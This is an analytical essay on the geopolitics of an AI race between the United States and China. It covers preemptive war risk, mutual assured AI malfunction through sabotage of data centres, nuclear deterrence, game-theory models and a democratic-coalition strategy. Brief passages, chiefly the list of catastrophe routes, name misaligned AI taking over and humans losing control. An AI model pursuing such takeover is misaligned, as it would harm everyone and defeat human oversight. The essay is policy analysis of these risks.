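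Thierer's argument about discovery is a serious problem for the New '90s scenario, in which the United States needs to stay ahead for years. American companies reached the frontier by competing, and a single agency that backed the wrong method could lose a lead of several months without noticing. His case against soft nationalisation is weaker, since a government can hold a small stake without choosing a company's research. He also offers less to people who mainly fear theft or an uncontrollable model, because taxes and general rules do not stop a foreign intelligence service, and companies in a market discover which products are dangerous partly by selling them.

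## How rivals might respond

Even if the United States organised its own AI development well, the New '90s scenario would happen only if China did not use force to stop the American lead from growing. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the war scenario of Pavel and colleagues, China comes to fear permanent inferiority and takes military risks to avoid it, and AGI development halts.

### Acting before it is too late

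RAND compares that scenario to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from America and had stocks for roughly two years. Its navy calculated that it would have about 70 per cent of American naval strength at the end of 1941 but only about 30 per cent by 1944, because Congress had approved an enormous shipbuilding programme. Few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war, but they attacked because they thought waiting would be worse.

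Advanced chips are now something like what oil was for Japan in 1941, and a Chinese planner who believed in an intelligence explosion could likewise expect China's relative strength to decline. But in 1941 neither side had nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in early 2025. These give China protection against conquest that Japan never had, and the much larger American arsenal makes attacking the United States far more dangerous than it was in 1941.

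*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state can pursue superintelligence for military advantage without a serious risk of war in only three cases: its rivals do not understand what the technology could do, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals think they can still win. Rivals' ignorance is hard to rely on when American executives publish their hopes for the technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", an idea close to the New '90s in both name and content. Secrecy is unlikely because the data centres are too big to hide. Rivals will also stop believing they can win as the American lead grows, so a commanding lead could be more dangerous than a narrow one.

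An attack could stop short of all-out war. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to destroy enough American computing infrastructure to remove the lead, gambling that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. A rival could also slow American progress without striking American soil by targeting Taiwan's chip factories. In the New '90s scenario, the United States has largely ended its dependence on those factories, but it would have been vulnerable while it was still building its own.

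There are good reasons to think China would hold back. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think the risk of an attack would be much greater if one side's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a rival on the verge of permanent dominance might seem a worse threat.

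China might also prefer to let the United States build AGI first. In a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Chinese leaders may plan to be fast followers and expect to put AGI to better use than its inventors. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could effectively use an AGI built by a private company.

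If China can buy chips, query American models or steal their weights, it can catch up peacefully, or at least quietly. The more the United States closes those routes, the longer its lead will last, but the fewer alternatives to force China will have. A shorter lead with those routes partly open is probably safer.

Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack others to preserve its advantage, much as some Americans proposed in the 1940s. In the New '90s scenario, the US government would restrict AI because it believed the technology was too dangerous to spread, and that belief would also be an argument for destroying a Chinese project that was about to succeed.

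### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this mutual danger could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because each knows that its rivals would sabotage the project. They consider sabotage relatively easy and believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

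A rival could begin by spying and secretly damaging a training run. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling system over the internet, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain these steps to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

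MAIM works only if states can detect a rival's bid in time, can stop it, and roughly agree on what counts as a bid. Each requirement is hard to meet.

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. The same building can serve customers, run a military simulation or improve the next model, and a better algorithm leaves no visible trace. A rival might also have only a few months to notice, decide and act if progress sped up as much as in the more extreme calculations about AI research. A government unsure of what it was seeing could easily wait too long, or attack a project that was no threat.

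The second requirement, reachable targets, has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Developers can spread their work over many sites and keep copies of a model's weights, so destroying one building may delay them by only weeks. Past sabotage has also caused only limited delays. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

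Sabotage that delays a nuclear programme by months has only a modest effect, because the programme takes many years. The same delay could matter more against a country whose AI lead is only months long, so sabotage could prevent the New '90s without destroying American AI. But the United States could also sabotage Chinese projects, and if both sides lost six months, the gap between them would stay the same.

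The punishment under MAIM is also much milder than under nuclear deterrence. A country that starts a nuclear war expects to lose its cities, whereas one that bids for AI dominance expects, at worst, to lose some data centres. If the sabotage fails, it may achieve dominance, so a government that thought it had even a 30 per cent chance of succeeding might reasonably try. The saboteur also has to consider the target's retaliation, which could go much further than wrecking a data centre.

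Thresholds are hard to agree on because AI improves gradually, without events as distinct as a nuclear test, and American companies train new models for ordinary commercial reasons. Beijing might be unwilling to risk war over any single improvement, even if the improvements together gave the United States a decisive advantage. Centralisation could provide a clearer signal. If Washington took over its leading laboratories, moved their staff to a guarded site and stopped foreign sales, China could reasonably conclude that a bid for dominance had begun.

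These problems make the threat of sabotage a poor basis for stability, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. The weapons may be good enough that a frightened government would be tempted to use them, yet too unreliable to deter an ambitious rival.

Mueller considers how a country could discourage such attacks. It can protect its laboratories, chip factories, power lines and researchers so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten retaliation, or it can reassure its rivals. Protection is expensive and slows research, and an attacker needs to find only one weak point. Protection also deters less when a cyberattack costs almost nothing, because the attack is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Retaliation depends on knowing who was responsible, which would be obvious after a missile strike but much less so after a training run failed for no clear reason.

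### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Rivals have most to fear if AGI threatens their second-strike capability. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps et al. that it will not. To escape retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or to build a nearly perfect defence against them, and he thinks AI makes neither likely.

Fearon points out that nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes an invasion far too dangerous. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won major wars. Fearon compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win, even if it is poorer and has worse conventional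 weapons. A country that became extremely rich through AGI would still have to compete in this way.

To succeed in a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, road-mobile missile launchers, bombers, and weapons in deep bunkers almost simultaneously. Suppose there are 100 targets, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. It would have only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each target. It could never rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little basis for trusting its estimate of its chances.

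AI would help with the search by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could solve some versions of this task, because the necessary information is missing and the number of possibilities is too large. The defender can also add decoys and move its launchers at random. If submarines did become easy to find at sea, nuclear powers could put them in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships.

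The arithmetic is similar for missile defence. If 50 warheads survive a first strike and the defence has a 98 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is still about a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Attackers can add warheads and decoys, use missiles that change course, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory and hide them there.

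These calculations assume that each weapon has to be dealt with separately. A cyberattack on the command system they all depend on is more worrying, because it could disable many of them at once. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now and can confirm orders with printed tables of random codes. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side repaired its communications. This reply is persuasive only for a country that has prepared before a crisis.

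Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. A countermeasure that works in principle may take years to build, and with a year's lead in AGI, the United States could develop a new way of tracking submarines before China had time to respond. Fearon accepts that an advance could temporarily weaken an existing nuclear force and set off a dangerous arms race. He doubts that a leader would choose a first strike even then, because nobody could test whether it would work, but he sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The analogy is a good reason to avoid certainty, but not to expect one outcome over another.

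Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A government that fears losing its weapons may prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, or let a computer make the decision. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, as China would be in the New '90s. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement had no means of verification.

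If Fearon is right, China would have less reason to start a war, and the New '90s would be safer than it first appears. The United States would also have less power, because it could not force China to give up anything China considered vital. American leverage would be largely limited to smaller matters over which nobody would threaten nuclear war, such as access to markets and technology.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller emphasises that a state may attack because it expects to lose its deterrent, even if it is wrong. The United States could not easily correct such a mistake. Washington would have to reveal what its AI could do to prove that it was unable to find Chinese submarines, and Beijing would have reason to suspect that Washington was hiding its most advanced capabilities.

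### Sabotage and cooperation as a game

Game theory can show how these fears combine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. When they play only once, they sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same structure in the familiar argument that if one country does not build AGI, a worse one will.

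*The Manhattan Trap* maintains that the real game is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. It gives these illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If the United States expects China to hold back, it gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If it expects China to race, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. China faces the same payoffs, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. In either case, neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

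The choice therefore depends on how likely the United States thinks China is to hold back. If it puts that probability at p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, an agreement could survive without very reliable inspectors.

The result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, each side would race even if it were sure the other would hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Root's first model. *The Manhattan Trap* chooses a low number because it expects a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy even to the winner. Someone who thinks those dangers are small will choose a higher number, and the game can't show which number is right.

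Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. A likely explanation is that a decisive victory would end the game, leaving nobody able to punish the winner.

Root's model allows cooperation once it includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. To see why in the table, suppose winning alone is worth 12, but any race or sabotage lowers both countries' payoffs by a further 4 on average because of the shared danger. Defecting against a cooperative rival is then worth only 8, less than the 10 from cooperation. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium, however, because a country that cooperates while its rival sabotages it gets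 −4, against −3 if it sabotages in return. Greater danger therefore gives both countries a reason to keep an agreement, but they still need enough trust to reach one.

*The Manhattan Trap* also shows how a government could sensibly choose to race even when the risk is very high. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that if they refrain, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and bring about something they consider equally bad. They would go ahead. If an agreement with inspections cut the second figure to 5 per cent, the same leaders would stop. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether inspections could reduce the risk that far. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that they could, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which are easier to tell apart from ordinary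 civilian AI than most military software is. More efficient algorithms would reduce that advantage.

Another RAND model is directly relevant to American policy in the New '90s. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A, and the second receives B, the benefits of adopting a technology that someone else invented. The larger the advantage of coming first relative to the risks, the more likely both countries are to accelerate.

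Suppose coming first is worth 100 points to a country, and accelerating alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. If the loser can still buy and use AGI freely, coming second is worth 80 points, and accelerating gains only 5 points on average. If the winner shuts the loser out, coming second is worth 20 points, and accelerating gains 20. A country that expects the extra danger to take away 10 points would hold back in the first case and accelerate in the second. By threatening to decide who gets AGI, Washington makes coming second worse for other countries and gives them a stronger reason to race before it decides.

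The models leave out a lot. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model are identical, but China has fewer chips than the United States. The models also treat each government as a single player, though an American president may be unable to make private companies keep a promise. The models are most useful for identifying which beliefs have to change before cooperation makes sense.

### Would faster development be safer?

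The political scientist Sarah Kreps and her colleagues question whether racing is the main problem. They argue that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do. This uncertainty creates a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Those states assume the worst and build up their own capabilities, which alarms the first state. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. If AGI arrived sooner, they reason, the period of uncertainty would be shorter.

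She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. It could forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade, for example, or how sanctions would affect other countries. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but use some common methods to test them. Rival leaders would be less likely to start a war by accident if their systems gave them similar forecasts of where a crisis was heading.

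This argument requires governments to see one another's test results and the scale of their training, though not the details of their models. Kreps acknowledges that a country could lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secretive, and that leaders might trust a mistaken forecast too much. Because her argument depends on moderate openness, it offers little support for the New '90s, where Washington guards its best systems from others. It supports a fast and fairly open transition, closer to RAND's coalition scenario.

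Openness may not calm a rival that is falling behind. If China could see clearly that American AI was improving much faster than its own, it would no longer be uncertain about its prospects, and Rendall and colleagues think this is when it would be most likely to attack. Better information prevents wars that result from misunderstanding, but not wars that a country starts because it correctly believes its position will get worse. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, it had a fairly accurate idea of how quickly the American navy would grow.

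Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposite case to Kreps in the same collection. He argues that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners and governments lack time to agree on standards or build ways of checking them. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote fits Brundage's forecast much better. Kreps worries about a long period of ambiguity, but if Brundage is right, it will be short anyway, and there is little to gain from shortening it further.

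Rendall and colleagues object to racing because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* treats war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as successive barriers that the winner of a race would have to get past. The risks add up, as they do with the scenario's six conditions. Even an 80 per cent chance of getting past each barrier would leave only about a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three, so a lead over China would not by itself make a New '90s likely.

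Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning, does not try to slow the race either. It would make the American AI industry resilient enough that an attack or accident could not cripple it, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons before an adversary is tempted into aggression by having them. It aims to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, however AGI arrives.

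The great advantage of resilience is that the United States can pursue it without knowing when AGI will come, who will build it first or whether a lead would last. Spare power supplies, backup data centres and secure military communications would be useful in nearly every case. They would also make China less likely to attack, since an attack would achieve less. But resilience cannot stop an intelligence explosion in another country, and some defences look threatening to other countries. If the United States became confident that its AI industry could survive sabotage, China would lose whatever deterrent MAIM had given it.

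### Is China racing?

Most of these arguments assume that China wants AGI as badly as American leaders believe it does. The public evidence is mixed, but it does not show that China is running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were in such a race, and they see nothing like the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. That story helps American technology companies argue against regulation.

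Chinese policy has focused more on using AI than on inventing AGI. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in areas such as industry, health care and public administration. Chinese investment was also smaller than one would expect in an all-out race. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced in early 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company and Meta together spent several times as much on capital investment in 2025 alone.

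Some evidence suggests that China might compete to build AGI. In 2017, its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek has long described AGI as his company's aim, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The government may not share these companies' ambitions, but it can direct the companies, and it could adopt their goal much faster than it could start a programme from nothing.

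The lack of public evidence does not rule out a secret Chinese project, but one would be hard to hide because China is short of advanced chips and would have to take a large share of them out of commercial use. Chinese developers also often publish their model weights, which would be strange in a race for exclusive control, though it is a good way to win customers and weaken American competitors.

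The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which would make little sense if Washington were convinced the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world.

If Beijing does not believe that AGI will bring decisive power, it has little reason to attack American data centres, and the New '90s could begin without much resistance. But that calm would depend on Chinese scepticism, and a successful American AGI would be the best evidence against that scepticism. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one. An early sign of this might be Chinese laboratories no longer publishing their best models, although they could also stop for commercial reasons. A stronger sign would be the government starting to move chips and researchers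 out of competing companies and into a single project.

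## A lead held by democracies

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI care less about American power than about who would lead instead. They expect some country to dominate and would rather it were a democracy than China under the Communist Party. Few critics reject that preference, but they question whether a democratic lead is worth the risks of racing for it and whether the countries that held it would use it well.

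### The entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) proposed an "entente strategy", and credited a forthcoming RAND paper with roughly the same plan. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build more powerful systems quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits.

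In the entente, a group of allied democracies holds the large lead and the control over access that the United States holds in the New '90s scenario. Amodei thinks the entente is necessary because he sees no strong reason to believe that AI naturally favours democracy or peace. AI makes propaganda and surveillance easier, so democracies would have to shift the outcome in their favour themselves.

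He compares the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is also a warning, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Peaceful and military uses are even harder to separate in AI, where one model can design both medicines and weapons.

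Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. After adjusting for prices, China's output per person is roughly five times sub-Saharan Africa's, so reaching it at that rate would take about nine years, or ten allowing for population growth. He also guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

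These gains are a good reason to develop and share AI, but they do not require any coalition to be dominant. Making them conditional on political support could even delay them for people whose governments refused the terms, often without giving them a say.

### Amodei's later statements

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei puts more weight on the danger than he had before. He compares a country without powerful AI, facing a military that has it, to mice at war with humans. He fears that an intelligence explosion could give whoever starts it first a runaway advantage. A balance of power would not reassure him, because several autocracies could each use AI to permanently repress their own people. He wants democracies not to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres for the next several years, and to gain enough of a lead to contain autocracies.

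He also ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, because their governments could use AI against their own citizens. He would ban its use for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

Part of the 2026 essay is hard to reconcile with the bargain of 2024. Amodei supports using democracies' intelligence services to weaken autocracies from inside, and considers the view that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Chinese leaders who read this might doubt that any deal would leave them in power. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, suggests terms they would find easier to accept. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI. In return, they would agree not to build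 superintelligence of their own. But a promise to leave dictatorships alone would give up much of the moral appeal of a democratic lead.

In June 2026 Amodei took the idea to governments. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used a private lunch with President Trump and other G7 leaders to propose a US-led alliance that would set rules for AI. Canada supported the proposal, but it led to nothing binding.

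In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slower development and for working with China to gain time for safety. He also called for new restrictions on China and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. China's foreign ministry objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online quoted an expert who called his remarks "hostile" and "groundless". American commentators criticised him too. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of agitating for the AI cold war he says he does not want.

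A country can reasonably want both a lead and a slower pace, because a lead gives it time to pause. But a country that is trying to widen its lead will find it much harder to persuade a rival to slow down, since the rival would be agreeing to stay behind.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI means, including which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This question is awkward for supporters of the entente, because the more power they attribute to AI, the less confident they can be that its owners could control it.

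### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Whether a democratic coalition could keep its lead depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, organise the uncertainty around three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or level off for a long period with uneven abilities? Is it hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to copy what others invent? Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. Their answers combine into eight worlds:

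| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China races | Result, and Washington's main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | An arms race: reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | A "unipolar AI moment": use the lead responsibly |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Rapid proliferation: strengthen defences |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A fleeting unipolar window: prepare before it closes |
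| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race: get AI into wide use |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable lead: concentrate on safety and prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A race for users: export American systems |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | A technology like earlier ones: make allied systems the default |

World 2 is closest to the New '90s. Sullivan and Feldman think that, with no rival near the frontier, the United States could develop superintelligence at a measured pace, without a new Manhattan Project, and slow down when safety research fell behind. They want it to guard model weights, chips and key staff, and to stop China from buying the intellectual property of American AI companies that fail. Allies and partners would get secure access. At home, the government would spread the economic gains and help society withstand the disruption.

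In World 4 the United States also develops AGI first, but others can follow soon after they start trying. Holding back makes somewhat more sense here, because an American breakthrough could set off the rapid proliferation seen in World 3. It is still risky, since China might be racing in secret. If the United States goes ahead, it can use its short lead to build up its own and its allies' defences and put safeguards in place. It would also have to invest in robots and factories, because China would be selling cheap copies of American AI around the world.

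Washington could instead use the window to block other countries from reaching the frontier. Sullivan and Feldman mention this option but do not say how it would be done. It is hard to see what, short of sabotage or force, would stop countries that can catch up easily.

If superintelligence is near, the evidence from 2026 fits World 4 better than World 2. Chinese models trail by months, open models spread AI capabilities, and China does not appear to be running a crash programme. Better security, stricter chip controls or much faster automated research could make catching up harder and bring the situation closer to World 2, but World 2 might not last long. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1. The United States would then lose the calm period in which it was supposed to earn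 other countries' trust.

Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the government choose the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against it, and check how badly the policy would fail in the others. Intelligence agencies would watch how fast AI improves, how quickly rivals copy it and where China invests. These indicators provide the signposts that RAND's scenario lacks, but they come without thresholds for changing course. The approach does not settle the moral question, because Sullivan and Feldman's definition of success includes a continued American advantage.

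### How much risk is a democratic lead worth?

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, distinguishes racing out of national self-interest from racing because it is morally right. If everyone's interests count equally, the moral case depends on an American victory being much better for the world than the alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly attack the argument from self-interest and say the same objections defeat the moral one.

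In practice, most objections to a race for America's sake also apply to a race for humanity's sake, because a nuclear war or an AI that escaped control would harm the people the race was meant to protect. A race could still be bad for Americans but good for humanity if Americans took on a danger to spare everyone else a dictatorship.

A rough calculation shows how much better the American-led world would have to be. Give it a score of 100, and give a catastrophe such as human extinction 0. Suppose that if the world avoids catastrophe, either the United States or China will dominate, with even odds, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if the United States does not race. Racing improves the American odds but also raises the risk. The table gives the highest total risk at which racing would still be worthwhile:

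| Score of a world led by China | Racing raises the odds of an American lead from 50% to 60% | Racing raises them from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as bad as extinction | 21% | 41% |
| 50 | 11% | 21% |
| 80 | 7% | 11% |

For example, if a Chinese-led world scores 50, even odds of an American lead give an average of 75, or about 71 after allowing for the 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. With 80 per cent odds, the average is 90, so racing is better if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 79 per cent.

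The moral case for racing is therefore strong for someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as extinction and a race would greatly improve America's chances. It is weak for someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be only moderately worse than American dominance, or that a race would barely change America's chances. If an American race provoked a Chinese one and left America's chances at 50 per cent, no extra risk would be acceptable.

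The calculation also assumes that somebody must dominate. Suppose instead that without a race there is a 60 per cent chance that nobody does, and a 20 per cent chance each for the United States and China. The Chinese-led world still scores 50, and the chance of an American lead after a race is still 80 per cent. If a world that nobody dominates scores 80, the highest acceptable risk falls from 21 to about 18 per cent. If it scores 100, the same as an American-led world, the limit is 5 per cent, so racing is not worth any added danger. Amodei would give a world that nobody dominates a much lower score, because he expects autocracies to use AI on their own populations.

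How much danger racing adds is just as uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- Someone misuses an AI that obeys its owner.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions add up until society collapses.
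- People gradually hand over their power to machines.

Alignment directly prevents only the first of these. If the risks were independent and racing raised each from 1 to 3 per cent, the total would rise from about 5 to 14 per cent. That is above the limit in some cells of the table and below it in others. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

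People also disagree about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction might be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. People living under a dictatorship can hope to overthrow it, which is a reason to score it well above zero. But Amodei fears that AI could take away that hope.

The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* support holding back less strongly than the paper's conclusion does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring dominance. Even with these cuts, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there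 is any chance that the rival races.

The case for holding back therefore also depends on the claim that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. If China had an 80 per cent chance of holding back when the United States did, but only a 30 per cent chance when the United States raced, holding back would be worth 2.4 on average to the United States and racing 1.6. The claim is plausible, especially since China does not seem to be racing yet, but nobody can measure those probabilities.

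### The argument about control

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* traces much of this disagreement to the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. The "dominance doctrine" makes this assumption and holds that the first actor to build superintelligence would gain overwhelming power. The "extinction doctrine" accepts that such systems would be extremely powerful, but not that anyone would control them. Supporters of the entente hold the dominance doctrine, though they would rather press other countries into a non-proliferation agreement than attack them. They do not confidently predict that democracies will win, and they argue for going faster because democracies might lose.

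The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the entente a "suicide race". He thinks both sides would lose if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expects AGI to arrive before the means to control it. He proposes developing "tool AI" instead, which is controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as finding medicines or driving cars. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show with numbers that the risk was tiny. Tegmark compares this to jet engines, which have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing in any hour.

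Tegmark argues that both countries would gain far more from tool AI than either could gain by dominating the other. The arithmetic supports him on wealth. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output, so taking all of it would make the country almost four times as rich. Growth of 10 per cent a year, the lower end of what Amodei thinks powerful AI could bring, would produce the same increase in about 14 years. But tool AI might not produce such growth, and governments usually seek dominance more for security than for money.

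Security is also the weak point in Tegmark's plan. A country that gave up AGI might become vulnerable to a neighbour that did not, a risk it does not face when it bans an unsafe drug. He expects China and the United States to adopt strict standards out of self-interest and coordinate afterwards, but each would want to know beforehand that the other was doing the same. The boundary around AGI is also hard to draw, because giving a question-answering model software tools and a goal can turn it into an agent that carries out long projects.

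### Could a dominant power make believable promises?

If the United States did take the lead, other countries would need reason to believe it would not abuse its position. Patell and Guest examine how it could credibly promise not to threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. A promise that binds the United States today might do little to constrain it once AI had made the country much more powerful. The officials who made the promise could also leave office or change their minds, perhaps because of that power.

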